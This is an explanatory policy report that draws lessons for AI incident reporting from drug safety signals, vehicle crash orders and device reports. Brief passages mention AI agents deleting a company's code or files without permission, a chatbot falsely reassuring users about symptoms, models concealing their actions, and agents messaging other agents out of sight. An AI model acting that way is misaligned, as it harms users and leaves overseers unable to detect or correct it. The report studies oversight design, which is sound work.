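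In most countries, drug companies must report suspected reactions to their drugs, while doctors and patients can choose whether to. Companies sent 86% of the EU's reports in 2025, but a company often learns of a reaction only because a doctor or patient chose to tell it. Requiring companies to report therefore can't capture reactions they never hear about, and most reactions probably go unreported.

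The companies' duty is also simpler than the duties in the AI laws. In the American system for vaccines, the manufacturer must pass on any adverse event that anyone reports to it, whether or not it believes the vaccine was to blame, and others judge the cause. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider itself judges whether its AI system was to blame, which gives it much more room to conclude that there is nothing to report.

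### The two-by-two table

Staff have to put the reports into a common form before anyone can search them for patterns. They match each product to an official list, merge duplicates, and translate the reporter's words into standard terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can count as the same event.

A computer next compares how often an event appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all other drugs. The comparison uses four counts, shown here with invented numbers.

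| | This event | Any other event | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 19,900 | 20,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is the event's share of reports on the drug, a/(a+b), divided by its share of reports on all other drugs, c/(c+d). In the example, these shares are 30/1,000 = 0.03 and 100/20,000 = 0.005, so the ratio is 6. If the drug had the same mix of reports as the rest, only about five of its 1,000 reports would mention the event.

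Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed three minimum conditions for what they call a signal: at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance alone would tend to produce. The invented drug passes easily, with a chi-squared value of about 97.

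They then applied the test to the 15 newly marketed drugs with the highest levels of reporting in the Yellow Card database. It produced 481 signals for the years 1996 to 1998. About 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the disease that the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, about 82 signals, needed further investigation. The known reactions show that the method finds real effects, but the regulator learned nothing new about the drugs' dangers from five in six of the signals.

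### Why a high ratio does not prove causation

Evans and colleagues' 13% is an example of one way the ratio can mislead. People who take a cancer drug report many symptoms of cancer, so the drug can have a high ratio for a symptom it doesn't cause.

The ratio also compares reports with other reports, not with the number of patients who took the drug, so it can rise because a drug has improved. Suppose the maker of the invented drug changes a coating that upset people's stomachs, and 500 of the other complaints disappear. The 30 cases now make up 6% of the drug's reports, and the ratio doubles to 12, although the event is no more common than before.

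Publicity has a similar effect. If a newspaper links the drug to the event, doctors remember old cases and patients look up how to report. Suppose this brings in 60 more reports of the event, all describing real illnesses that would otherwise have gone unreported. The count rises from 30 of 1,000 reports to 90 of 1,060, and the ratio rises from 6 to about 17, even though the drug hasn't changed. Regulators call this stimulated reporting, and the usual precaution is to look separately at the reports that arrived before the news broke.

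Other formulas don't remove these problems. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* argues for ad/bc, which gives 6.2 in the example. The formula's main advantage is that it makes analysts treat the database like a case-control study, which compares people who had an event with people who didn't. Analysts then have to ask which reports belong in the comparison group. The paper also acknowledges that this makes the weaknesses of the data more obvious.

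A high ratio therefore gives an expert reason to read the 30 reports, search the medical literature and perhaps commission a study. It raises the probability that the drug is dangerous, but how much depends on how many harmless drugs would produce a similar ratio.

### How many signals lead to a change

In 2025 the European Medicines Agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. About 68% came from screening the database, 27% from scientific literature, and most of the rest from other regulators. By the end of the year the staff had closed 894 of them and sent 33 (2.7% of the 1,201) to the EU's drug-safety committee. National regulators contributed 27 more, so the committee assessed 60. It recommended new safety information for patients and doctors in 26 cases and was still working on 21. One case led to a formal review of a chikungunya vaccine that seemed to be putting elderly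 people in hospital.

About 85% of the 60 signals drew on reports in EudraVigilance. The share that depended mainly on such reports could be lower, because a few cases from the database might only have supported a finding from a clinical trial. The figure also leaves out safety changes that reached regulators by other routes, such as companies' periodic safety reviews.

An older test comes closer to measuring what the reports add. Researchers applied the proportional reporting ratio to EudraVigilance data from September 2003 to March 2007, when regulators added 405 medically important reactions to the official information on 191 products. The ratio would have identified 217 of them (54%) earlier than happened in practice. That is a good result for a calculation that takes a computer seconds, but the ratio would not have identified the other 46% any earlier.

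### RotaShield

RotaShield was the first American vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The FDA licensed it on 31 August 1998. By 7 July 1999 the national reporting system for vaccines had received reports of 15 vaccinated infants with intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine folds into another. Eight needed surgery, and all 15 recovered. These details come from *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

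Fifteen was not a high number. Infants sometimes develop intussusception without any vaccine, at a rate of about 51 per 100,000 a year in New York State. Doctors had given an estimated 1.5 million doses, so CDC expected 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose by chance alone. Among infants vaccinated before June, the period the dose estimate covers, the system had received only 11 reports of cases that began within a week of a dose, so the vaccine looked safe on a simple count.

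CDC had other reasons to worry. It knew that doctors don't report every case, so the true number was probably higher. Twelve of the 15 infants had also fallen ill within a week of a dose, whereas the cases should have been spread over a longer period if the vaccine had played no part. Part of this clustering may have come from the reporters, because a parent is more likely to blame a vaccine given a few days ago than one given two months ago. CDC was also already watching for this illness. Trials before licensing had found five cases among 10,054 infants who received a rotavirus vaccine and one among 4,633 who didn't, a difference too small to rule out chance.

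CDC began a wider investigation of the oral rotavirus vaccine on 27 May 1999, after only nine reports of intussusception (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001, *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*). Early data from a health insurer in northern California suggested that the risk was 5.7 times higher in the week after a dose, but with so few cases the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 50 times. Data from Minnesota also suggested a higher risk. In mid-July, seven weeks after the investigation began, CDC recommended that doctors stop giving the vaccine until November.

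It made that recommendation while stating that nobody had proved causation. A pause would do little harm because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, and better data would arrive before then. This made the pause a low-regret response to an uncertain warning.

The fuller studies confirmed the danger. In the two weeks after the first dose, the risk of intussusception was 20 to 30 times the normal level, and the vaccine caused one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. On 22 October a federal advisory committee withdrew its recommendation, and the manufacturer took the vaccine off the market that month. The trials before licensing had about 10,000 vaccinated infants, so they would be expected to include only one or two extra cases, hardly enough to settle the question.

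Reporting worked here, but it is less clear that withdrawing the vaccine was the right response outside the United States. CDC estimated that rotavirus killed about 20 American children a year, and that treatment for dehydration could prevent most severe complications. Worldwide, the virus killed about 600,000 a year, and a vaccine with a risk of one or two in 10,000 might have been well worth using where children couldn't get that treatment.

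### Vioxx

Vioxx, a painkiller that the drug company Merck sold widely for arthritis, went on sale in the United States in 1999. A clinical trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with another painkiller, but Merck argued that this was because the other drug protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a later trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people who took it than among people who took a placebo. The difference became apparent only after about 18 months of treatment.

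The reporting system was poorly suited to detecting heart attacks caused by a painkiller. Heart attacks are common among people old enough to have arthritis, and one caused by a drug looks like any other. A doctor treating a 67-year-old who had taken a painkiller for a year and a half had little reason to suspect the drug.

A drug can do a lot of harm without standing out in the reports. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people in their sixties take a painkiller for a year. Without it, 10,000 of them would have had a heart attack, and the drug causes 5,000 more. If doctors report one heart attack in 200 as a possible drug reaction, the regulator receives 75 reports instead of the 50 it would receive if the drug caused no heart attacks. That difference is easy to mistake for ordinary variation or a slight change in doctors' habits. A million infants vaccinated with RotaShield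 would have had 100 to 200 extra bowel obstructions. The painkiller harms at least 25 times as many people, but its effect is much harder to notice because it raises a common risk by half, while RotaShield multiplied a rare one by 20.

A clinical trial can find such an effect even if nobody suspects the drug, because researchers randomly assign people to the drug or the placebo and then count every heart attack in both groups.

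### Which harms reports reveal

Spontaneous reports, which people submit when they suspect a drug has caused harm, reveal rare, distinctive and prompt harms better than common, delayed ones. A few cases of a rare harm stand out because the background rate is low. A distinctive harm makes people suspicious enough to report it, and when a harm appears soon after someone takes a drug, it is obvious what to suspect.

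A harm doesn't need all three features. Thalidomide's effects appeared months after the mother took the drug, but the malformations were so unusual that a doctor still connected them with it. The EU's list for 2025 includes other reactions that a patient would find hard to miss, such as unusual eyelash growth with the cancer drug afatinib and skin reactions around tattoos with a group of drugs that includes several melanoma treatments. The committee recommended new safety information for both, but decided only to continue routine monitoring of a possible link between high doses of folic acid and cancer. However, it also recommended new information about blood cancers for clozapine, an antipsychotic. Its decisions don't rest on reports alone.

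Some AI failures have all three features. Wei and Heim mention an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Companies rarely lose all their code, the owner notices within hours, and the tool with access to the files is an obvious possible cause. A handful of such reports would be enough for the developer to look for a fault and for other customers to restrict what the tool can do.

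Suppose a chatbot tends to reassure people who ask about a cough that won't go away. Some of them see a doctor three months later than they otherwise would have, and a few of those turn out to have lung cancer that has spread. Late diagnosis was common before chatbots existed, so these cases don't stand out. The doctor doesn't know about the conversation, and the patient may have forgotten it. Even if this happened to thousands of people, a reporting system might receive almost nothing. Detecting the harm would take a comparison more like the Vioxx trial, such as a study of how advanced the disease was in patients who had consulted a chatbot and in similar patients who hadn't.

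This weakens one popular argument for AI reporting, that social media shows what happens without such reporting. Stanford HAI says platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically, so policymakers were largely unaware of the risks until problems such as damage to mental health forced them to react. But teenage depression is common, develops slowly and has many causes. Individual reports would probably have been a poor way to detect social media's contribution, and giving independent researchers regular access to the platforms' data would have been much more useful.

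Fraud is an intermediate case. A victim who joins a video call with a fake version of a colleague may realise that AI was involved. Someone who falls for a well-written email will report it as fraud, if at all, and neither they nor the police can tell whether a model wrote it. The developer has better evidence because it can see the request to write the email.

### What doesn't carry over from drugs

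The method relies on a stable product. RotaShield stayed the same during the seven months or so in which the 15 infants fell ill. In that time, an AI developer might have replaced its model or changed the model's instructions several times. If analysts count each version as a new product, reports about a persistent fault are divided among versions, and every version may fall short of the three-case minimum. If they count all versions as one product, older reports obscure a fault that first appears in the latest update. A sensible database would record the exact version and let analysts count both ways. Frequent updates do have one benefit. A sudden jump in complaints on the day of an update suggests that the update is responsible, and drug regulators seldom get such a clue.

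An AI model also has far more uses than a drug. Suppose programmers mostly use one model and teenagers mostly use another for conversation. Self-harm will make up a larger share of reports about the second, even if both models would respond identically to the same teenager. The cancer drug has a high ratio for symptoms of cancer for the same reason. The remedy is to compare models within one kind of use, which requires reporters to say what they were using the model for. It also requires agreement on what counts as the same product. The EU's list of medicines identifies each product by details such as its active ingredient, strength and pharmaceutical form. An equivalent for AI agents would need to record at least the model version, the operator's instructions, the tools available and the permissions.

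There is no agreed dictionary of AI events either. Suppose two coding agents each attract 1,000 reports, and 30 of the reports on each describe the agent deleting files without permission. The first agent's company records all 30 as "unauthorised action", while the second's records three that way and 27 as "data loss". The rate of unauthorised action then looks 0.03/0.003 = 10 times higher for the first agent, although both were reported equally often for the same behaviour. The medical dictionary works because regulators require companies to use it, and an AI dictionary would probably need a similar requirement. It would also need frequent additions, since nobody would have included "agent leaves messages for other agents" a few years ago.

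Less obviously, the ratio only detects faults that are more common in one product than in the others. If a popular competitor in the table's example had the same defect and added 400 reports of the event to the comparison group, the other products would have 500 such reports out of 20,400, and the ratio would fall from 6 to 1.2. Drug-safety analysts call this masking. It could be worse in AI, where a few developers train similar models in similar ways. If every leading model had begun to conceal its actions, no model's share of such reports would look unusual. A regulator would also need to track the total number of reports over time, but publicity can distort that number.

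Drug reports also usually pass through a trained person. Health professionals are the largest group of Yellow Card reporters, and patients sent about 6% of the EU's reports directly in 2025. Most users of an AI product have no trained person to report through, so more of their reports will describe a misunderstanding or leave out important details.

AI developers can follow up a report much more easily than drug regulators can. After the first RotaShield reports, investigators had to find cases in 19 states and work out which infants had been vaccinated. A developer with good logs can search them for similar failures and count how many times people used the system, which gives the total needed to calculate a failure rate. It can also run the same task several hundred times to see how often the failure recurs, whereas doctors can rarely repeat a dangerous reaction on purpose. A suspicion about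 an AI system could therefore become a reasonably firm estimate in days, provided that the developer has kept the version in question and is willing to investigate.

### Proposals to copy the system

The fullest recent proposal comes from Gailmard and colleagues, who compared 11 American reporting systems. They recommend making developers report only a narrowly defined set of severe events at first, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and newly emerging malicious behaviour. They argue that broad or vague criteria produce so many inconsistent, low-priority reports that real dangers are hard to find. Users and the firms that build on the models could report less serious harms voluntarily. The government would regularly review the list of mandatory events and extend it as the government's capacity grew.

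A narrow start is easier to run, but a list of severe events drawn up in advance would leave out many of the surprises that the drug system can catch. Somebody must already have recognised a severe event as severe and connected it with the product, whereas much of the value of drug reports comes from suspicions that nobody has yet confirmed. The way the FDA sorts events suggests a possible solution. According to Gailmard and colleagues, it asks both how serious an event was and whether it was unexpected, meaning that nobody had observed or documented it before. An AI law could require developers to report new kinds of failure even when the damage was small, while letting them submit totals for familiar ones. Developers would then need a public list of known failures, like the list of side effects that comes with a medicine.

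Lawmakers could also require AI developers to forward reports of suspected harm, as vaccine makers must. If this duty covered every complaint about a chatbot, the regulator would receive more reports than it could handle. It would be more manageable if it covered only a few easily recognised types of complaint, such as any message from a business customer alleging that an agent deleted, moved or disclosed data without instructions. The developer would forward these without first deciding whether its agent was at fault.

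Gailmard and colleagues want AI failures to be reported through existing systems where possible, so a failure in an aircraft would go to the aviation system and one in a medical product to the FDA. To avoid scattering the evidence, they suggest cross-references between agencies and perhaps a central AI office. Wei and Heim describe another option, a single system modelled on the FDA's MedWatch programme, with different forms for different kinds of reporter. This would keep the evidence together, but the system's staff would know less about each industry.

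Whoever receives the reports should probably analyze them too. In February 2018 the EU began a pilot, since ended, in which drug companies searched EudraVigilance for signals about some of their own products. By the end of 2025 regulators had received 61 separate notifications, judged 13 valid and confirmed one. These figures understate what the companies found, because they could also raise concerns in other ways. But in 2025 alone, regulators' own screening and reviews produced 60 confirmed signals. The same companies routinely supply most of the reports in the database, which suggests that a legal duty is better at making firms hand over information than at making them find patterns in it.

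## What have mandatory reports on automated vehicles and medical AI shown?

In the United States, makers of cars and medical devices have for years had to report failures of products containing AI. Car reports have given the road-safety regulator usable warnings about specific faults, sometimes many months late, but they are a poor guide to which company's cars are safest. The medical device rules are much better suited to a device that breaks or injures a patient than to an algorithm whose answers slowly get worse.

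### Which crashes companies must report

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automation, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. This Standing General Order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to pay attention throughout.

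NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules, in force since 16 June 2025.

| Deadline | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after notice | A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, plus any crash after which a vehicle needs towing |
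| 15th of the following month | Nothing | Other crashes with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck something |

A company must report such a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whether or not the system was to blame. The deadline runs from when the company receives notice, which can be an unverified news story, lawsuit or customer complaint. NHTSA leaves companies less to decide than the EU's AI Act does, but it therefore also receives reports of crashes in which the automation was not at fault. A company that doesn't report fully and truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

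The 2025 amendment relaxed several rules, including the one-day deadline for reporting a death, a trip to hospital or a collision involving a vulnerable road user. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency often took several days to follow up on these reports, and that most companies contacted it directly about the most notable crashes anyway. The agency also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, because the duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion.

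Two of the changes removed information. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* notes that companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only listed consequence is that the car needs towing. Companies also no longer file a monthly statement when they have nothing to report, so the absence of a report could mean either that a company had no crashes or that it failed to report them.

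In May 2026 NHTSA applied to keep collecting the reports for another three years under the same rules. Based on earlier filings, it expects about 3,700 new reports a year on driver assistance, which it considers a high-end estimate, and about 5,400 on automated driving.

### Four crashes in glare, fog and dust

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian in poor visibility. Tesla reported the crash 212 days later, on 27 June 2024. It isn't clear when Tesla first received notice of the crash, so the delay doesn't by itself prove a violation. The day after reporting it, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when the car's cameras cannot see properly. Preparing the report may have led Tesla to examine the crash more closely, or Tesla may have discovered the crash late and started work on the report and the update at the same time.

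On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four reports under the order as the reason. In each, a Tesla had crashed after entering an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. NHTSA could see this pattern without knowing how often FSD crashed per mile.

By 18 March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine such crashes and moved to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage of investigation. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect that its view was impaired or warned the driver only immediately before impact. The Associated Press's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that the analysis could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles.

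The value of Tesla's update is less certain. According to the Associated Press, Tesla told regulators that the update would have prevented three of the nine crashes. NHTSA wrote only that it "may have affected" three of them. When NHTSA began the engineering analysis, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The order produced a usable warning here about a specific fault in a widely used product, but nearly 11 months passed between the fatal crash and the investigation. The most important design feature was a reporting trigger that required no interpretation. Tesla had to report a serious crash that happened with FSD on, whether or not it recognised a visibility problem. NHTSA's older early-warning system would probably have missed the pattern, because its reports arrive quarterly, cover deaths only when somebody alleges a defect, and do not identify which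 vehicles have automation.

### Late reports and missing near misses

Tesla was slow to report other crashes besides the fatal one. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025).

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 120 reports with potentially concerning delays. One of them is among the four reports that prompted the visibility investigation. The agency also asked Tesla about crashes that customers had allegedly described in complaints or warranty claims but Tesla had never reported. If Tesla's systems were slow to alert it to the crashes, as its explanation suggests, a short deadline did little good in these cases. OpenAI had the same problem with its agents in 2026.

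The order covers only crashes, so a car that runs a red light and hits nothing does not trigger a report, and NHTSA has to learn of such near misses in other ways. In October 2025 it opened an investigation of FSD cars that broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists owners' complaints, reports under the order and media reports as the sources of the concern. By December the agency was looking at 62 complaints, up from 58 reported incidents two months earlier, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*.

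A newer case, involving no crashes, appears in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools. The evidence was three links to video footage, and in October 2026 NHTSA began to consider whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, the company could probably have found the speeding in its own data long before a member of the public filmed it. Speeding in a school zone would also be easy to define in law as a near miss, because a computer can compare the car's speed with the limit.

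### What Cruise left out

One company also filed its report under the order on time but left out the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she fell under it. It stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. The car had not detected her there and was trying to pull over, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

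The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed the report due within one day. The form asked for a description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging, and did so again in its follow-up report on 11 October. Cruise did not file a report that included the dragging until 3 November, a month after the crash.

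However, NHTSA's *Consent Order* acknowledges that Cruise had given the agency the full video on 3 October, before filing its first report. The regulator had the crucial evidence within a day and did not have to rely on Cruise's description of the crash. An AI law could secure similar evidence by requiring developers to submit an agent's original logs along with their account of an incident.

Cruise suffered several consequences:

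- California revoked its licence to carry passengers without a driver, and within about a month it had recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as Fortune (2024) reported.
- The California Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise* (2024).
- In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them.
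- In November 2024 it admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence the investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that it cooperate and reform.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, which probably mattered less to Cruise than losing its California licence. The reports gave poor warning of the danger because Cruise concealed it for a month. The reporting duty was more useful for enforcement, because the form specifically required details of what happened after the crash, and NHTSA and prosecutors could therefore show what was missing. Cruise's lawyers would have had more room to dispute the omission if the form had required only "relevant information".

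### Why the counts cannot rank companies

Anyone can download the crash reports and count them by company, but the counts don't show which companies' vehicles are safer. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they have on the road or how far these travel. Companies also differ greatly in how well they can detect crashes. Some manufacturers receive data from the car almost immediately, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the automation was on.

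An example with invented numbers shows how the two problems combine.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with assistance on | 1 billion | 200 million |
| Reportable crashes | 500 | 200 |
| Share that the maker learns about | 90% | 10% |
| Reports filed | 450 | 20 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.45 | 0.1 |

Maker B's cars crash twice as often per mile, yet Maker A files more than 22 times as many reports. Publishing the mileage would only partly correct this, because Maker A would still appear 4.5 times as dangerous. The order also gives companies little reason to report more completely, because it doesn't require them to seek further details after a first report.

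Comparisons between the two technologies are unreliable too. NHTSA expects more reports on automated driving than on driver assistance, even though driver assistance is in millions of cars. Almost half of the expected reports on automated driving concern minor crashes that driver-assistance companies don't have to report. Companies have also sometimes confused the two categories when filing.

Duplicates inflate the totals because two companies with different information can still report the same crash. NHTSA assigns a shared identifier to reports of the same crash, but it can miss a match if a field such as the vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong. The 2025 amendment also changed which crashes companies must report, so a fall in reports after June 2025 could reflect the new rules instead of safer cars.

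Redactions mainly affect outsiders, since NHTSA receives the full reports. Companies can ask it to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) questioned how much the public can learn from records with such gaps. Without the narratives, an independent researcher would have had trouble noticing that four crashes involved glare, fog or dust.

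NHTSA could choose to collect the missing mileage data. Its agreement with Cruise required the company to report, usually every 90 days, how many vehicles it operated and how many miles they drove in each zip code. Cruise also had to report major software updates and known traffic violations. Roughly these data would be needed to tell whether a rise in crashes came from more driving or from a worse product. A comparable rule for AI agents would require developers to report the number of runs, the versions in use and the kinds of task.

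### California's disengagement reports

For years, California required companies testing automated cars to file annual reports of their disengagements, the occasions when the automation failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. These reports included the miles driven, the denominator that the federal order lacks. But companies had a good deal of freedom in deciding which takeovers were necessary for safety.

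Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies with identical cars each drive a million miles, and each company's test drivers take over 1,000 times. One counts every takeover and reports a disengagement every 1,000 miles. The other replays the takeovers in a simulator, decides that 950 were unnecessary, and reports a disengagement every 20,000 miles. The second company appears to be 20 times as good. A company could also improve its figure by testing on easier roads or, more dangerously, by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening.

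Disengagements could still be a useful warning within one company. If the company's routes and its definition of a disengagement stayed the same, a sudden increase after a software update would suggest the update had made the car worse. The company could act on that within days, but a regulator relying on an annual report might not hear of it until the company had replaced the software. Disengagements by test drivers also can't provide a warning when a car has nobody at the wheel, as in the Cruise crash.

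The word "significant" in the federal definition of a control incident gives AI developers similar freedom. NHTSA's triggers are better in this respect because two companies are unlikely to disagree about whether an air bag deployed.

### Medical devices and gradual failure

American manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA, generally within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The second duty covers many near misses, which most of the AI laws leave out. Both duties apply to devices that use AI, such as software that looks for signs of cancer in scans.

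These rules work best for failures that someone can recognise as an event. If a sensor cracks or a program attaches one patient's results to another's record, staff can usually identify what went wrong and when. A wrong answer from an algorithm is harder to classify. Software designed to find 90% of cancers will miss one in ten even when it works as specified, so a single miss is not clearly a malfunction. If the patient is seriously harmed, the manufacturer may still have to report the case, but someone must first connect the late diagnosis to the software.

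Drift, a gradual decline in performance as conditions change, is therefore easy to miss. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner, and the new images differ slightly from those used to train the software. The software now finds 80% of cancers instead of 90%. If 60 of the hospital's patients have cancer that year, it misses 12 instead of six (these numbers are invented). Each extra miss looks like the earlier ones, and a radiologist may catch some of them without telling anyone.

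Poor performance in one group of patients can be just as hard to see. For example, a program that checks photographs of moles could find 900 of 1,000 melanomas, matching its advertised 90%, and still perform poorly in one group.

| Invented example | Melanomas | Found | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with lighter skin | 950 | 870 | 80 | 8% |
| Patients with darker skin | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40% |
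| All patients | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |

Only 20 of the 100 misses are in patients with darker skin, so even a complete set of reports could give the impression that the problem mostly affects everyone else. Recording each patient's skin colour alone would not correct this, because incident reports leave out the 900 melanomas that the program found, which are needed to calculate the last column.

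Device reports should therefore warn of broken hardware and abrupt software failures, often within weeks of the manufacturer learning of them. Detecting drift or bias requires regular audits that compare the software's answers with confirmed diagnoses, separately for each hospital and patient group. These limits also matter for the EU's AI Act, which largely leaves the reporting of injuries from AI medical devices to the existing device rules.

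## How much goes unreported, and what does silence prove?

Reporting systems differ widely in how much they catch. In a typical study, drug regulators had heard about only 6% of the drug reactions that researchers found by looking closely. Pilots, airport staff and others report an estimated 91% of airliner collisions with birds and other animals at major American airports. Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI incidents gets reported. Until somebody does, a year without reports will be weak evidence that AI systems behaved well.

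### Where reports get lost

Before a regulator can receive a report, somebody has to detect the event, recognise that it is reportable, and file the report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's monitoring detects half of its control incidents, that staff recognise 40% of those as reportable, and that the company files reports on 60% of the ones they recognise. Reporting completeness is the product of the three:

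0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12

Out of 100 incidents, the company detects 50, recognises 20 and reports 12. The regulator never hears about the other 88, even though none of the three figures looks disastrous on its own.

Fines mostly affect the last step. If a heavy fine made this company file every report that its staff thought necessary, completeness would rise only to 20%. Raising detection from 50% to 90% would raise completeness slightly more, even if nothing else changed. To reach 90% overall, the company would have to succeed about 97% of the time at every step.

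Some of the 2026 incidents, such as Anthropic's false police tip, stalled at the first step. Others, such as the June alert at OpenAI, stalled at the second.

### Drug reactions, hospital harm and bird strikes

To measure how many cases a reporting system misses, researchers need a more thorough count to compare with the official one. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) collected 37 studies from 12 countries that had made this comparison. In the median study, 94% of the reactions researchers found had never reached the official system, and in the middle half of the studies the figure was between 82% and 98%. Even in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share missing was 85%.

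Reporting rates vary widely around the median, depending on the place and the condition. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. The national programme had received reports of 4% of them. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.

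The second count can be incomplete too. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared Britain's Yellow Card reports with hospital records for 20 types of drug reaction. For one type there were no Yellow Cards, while for another there were 130 for every 100 cases in the hospital records. Having more reports than recorded cases means the hospital records were missing cases, so dividing reports by recorded cases can make a reporting system look more complete than it is.

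A study of American hospitals separates the steps better. Inspectors from the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) looked for harm among 770 patients who had left hospital in October 2018, all covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. They later asked hospitals about 266 of the harm events they had found. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 49% of these events were missing from the hospitals' own incident systems and that it was unclear whether another 16% had been recorded, leaving about 35% that definitely had been.

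HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm. Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that in 46% of the unrecorded cases, staff did not think the event was harm. A threat of punishment does little to get an event reported when nobody recognizes it as reportable.

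The inspectors also tested whether hospitals obeyed a legal duty to report. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 events that hospitals had recorded. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside body, and they reported only five (33%). They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 (9%). The legal duty may explain some of this difference, but the events it covered were probably also more serious. With only 15 cases, the true compliance rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

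Reporting can become more complete over time. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) notes that the same inspectors found hospitals missing 86% of harm events in 2012.

The 91% for airliners is an estimate by Richard Dolbeer, a wildlife specialist who advises the US Department of Agriculture. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) says the estimate covers strikes from 2009 to 2013 on commercial aircraft at airports certified for passenger service. For strikes that damaged the aircraft, the estimate is 93%. However, Avionics Today (2015) reported that Dolbeer had found that 47% of strikes in the same years reached the database. Both figures could be right if the lower one covers every kind of aircraft, because strikes on small private aircraft and at the airports they use are reported much less often. About 85% of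 the reports in 2024 concerned commercial aircraft. With that share, the two estimates are consistent if people report only about one in eight of the other strikes.

### Why so many bird strikes reach the database

A bird strike often leaves a dent, some feathers or a carcass on the runway, and several people have a chance to notice. In 2024 airport staff filed 63% of the reports, pilots 18% and air traffic controllers 10%, according to the FAA. For 16% of strikes, the database received more than one type of report. If a pilot hits a small bird without feeling it, someone who later finds the bird can still report the strike. The evidence also needs little interpretation, and people seldom blame the pilot for the strike.

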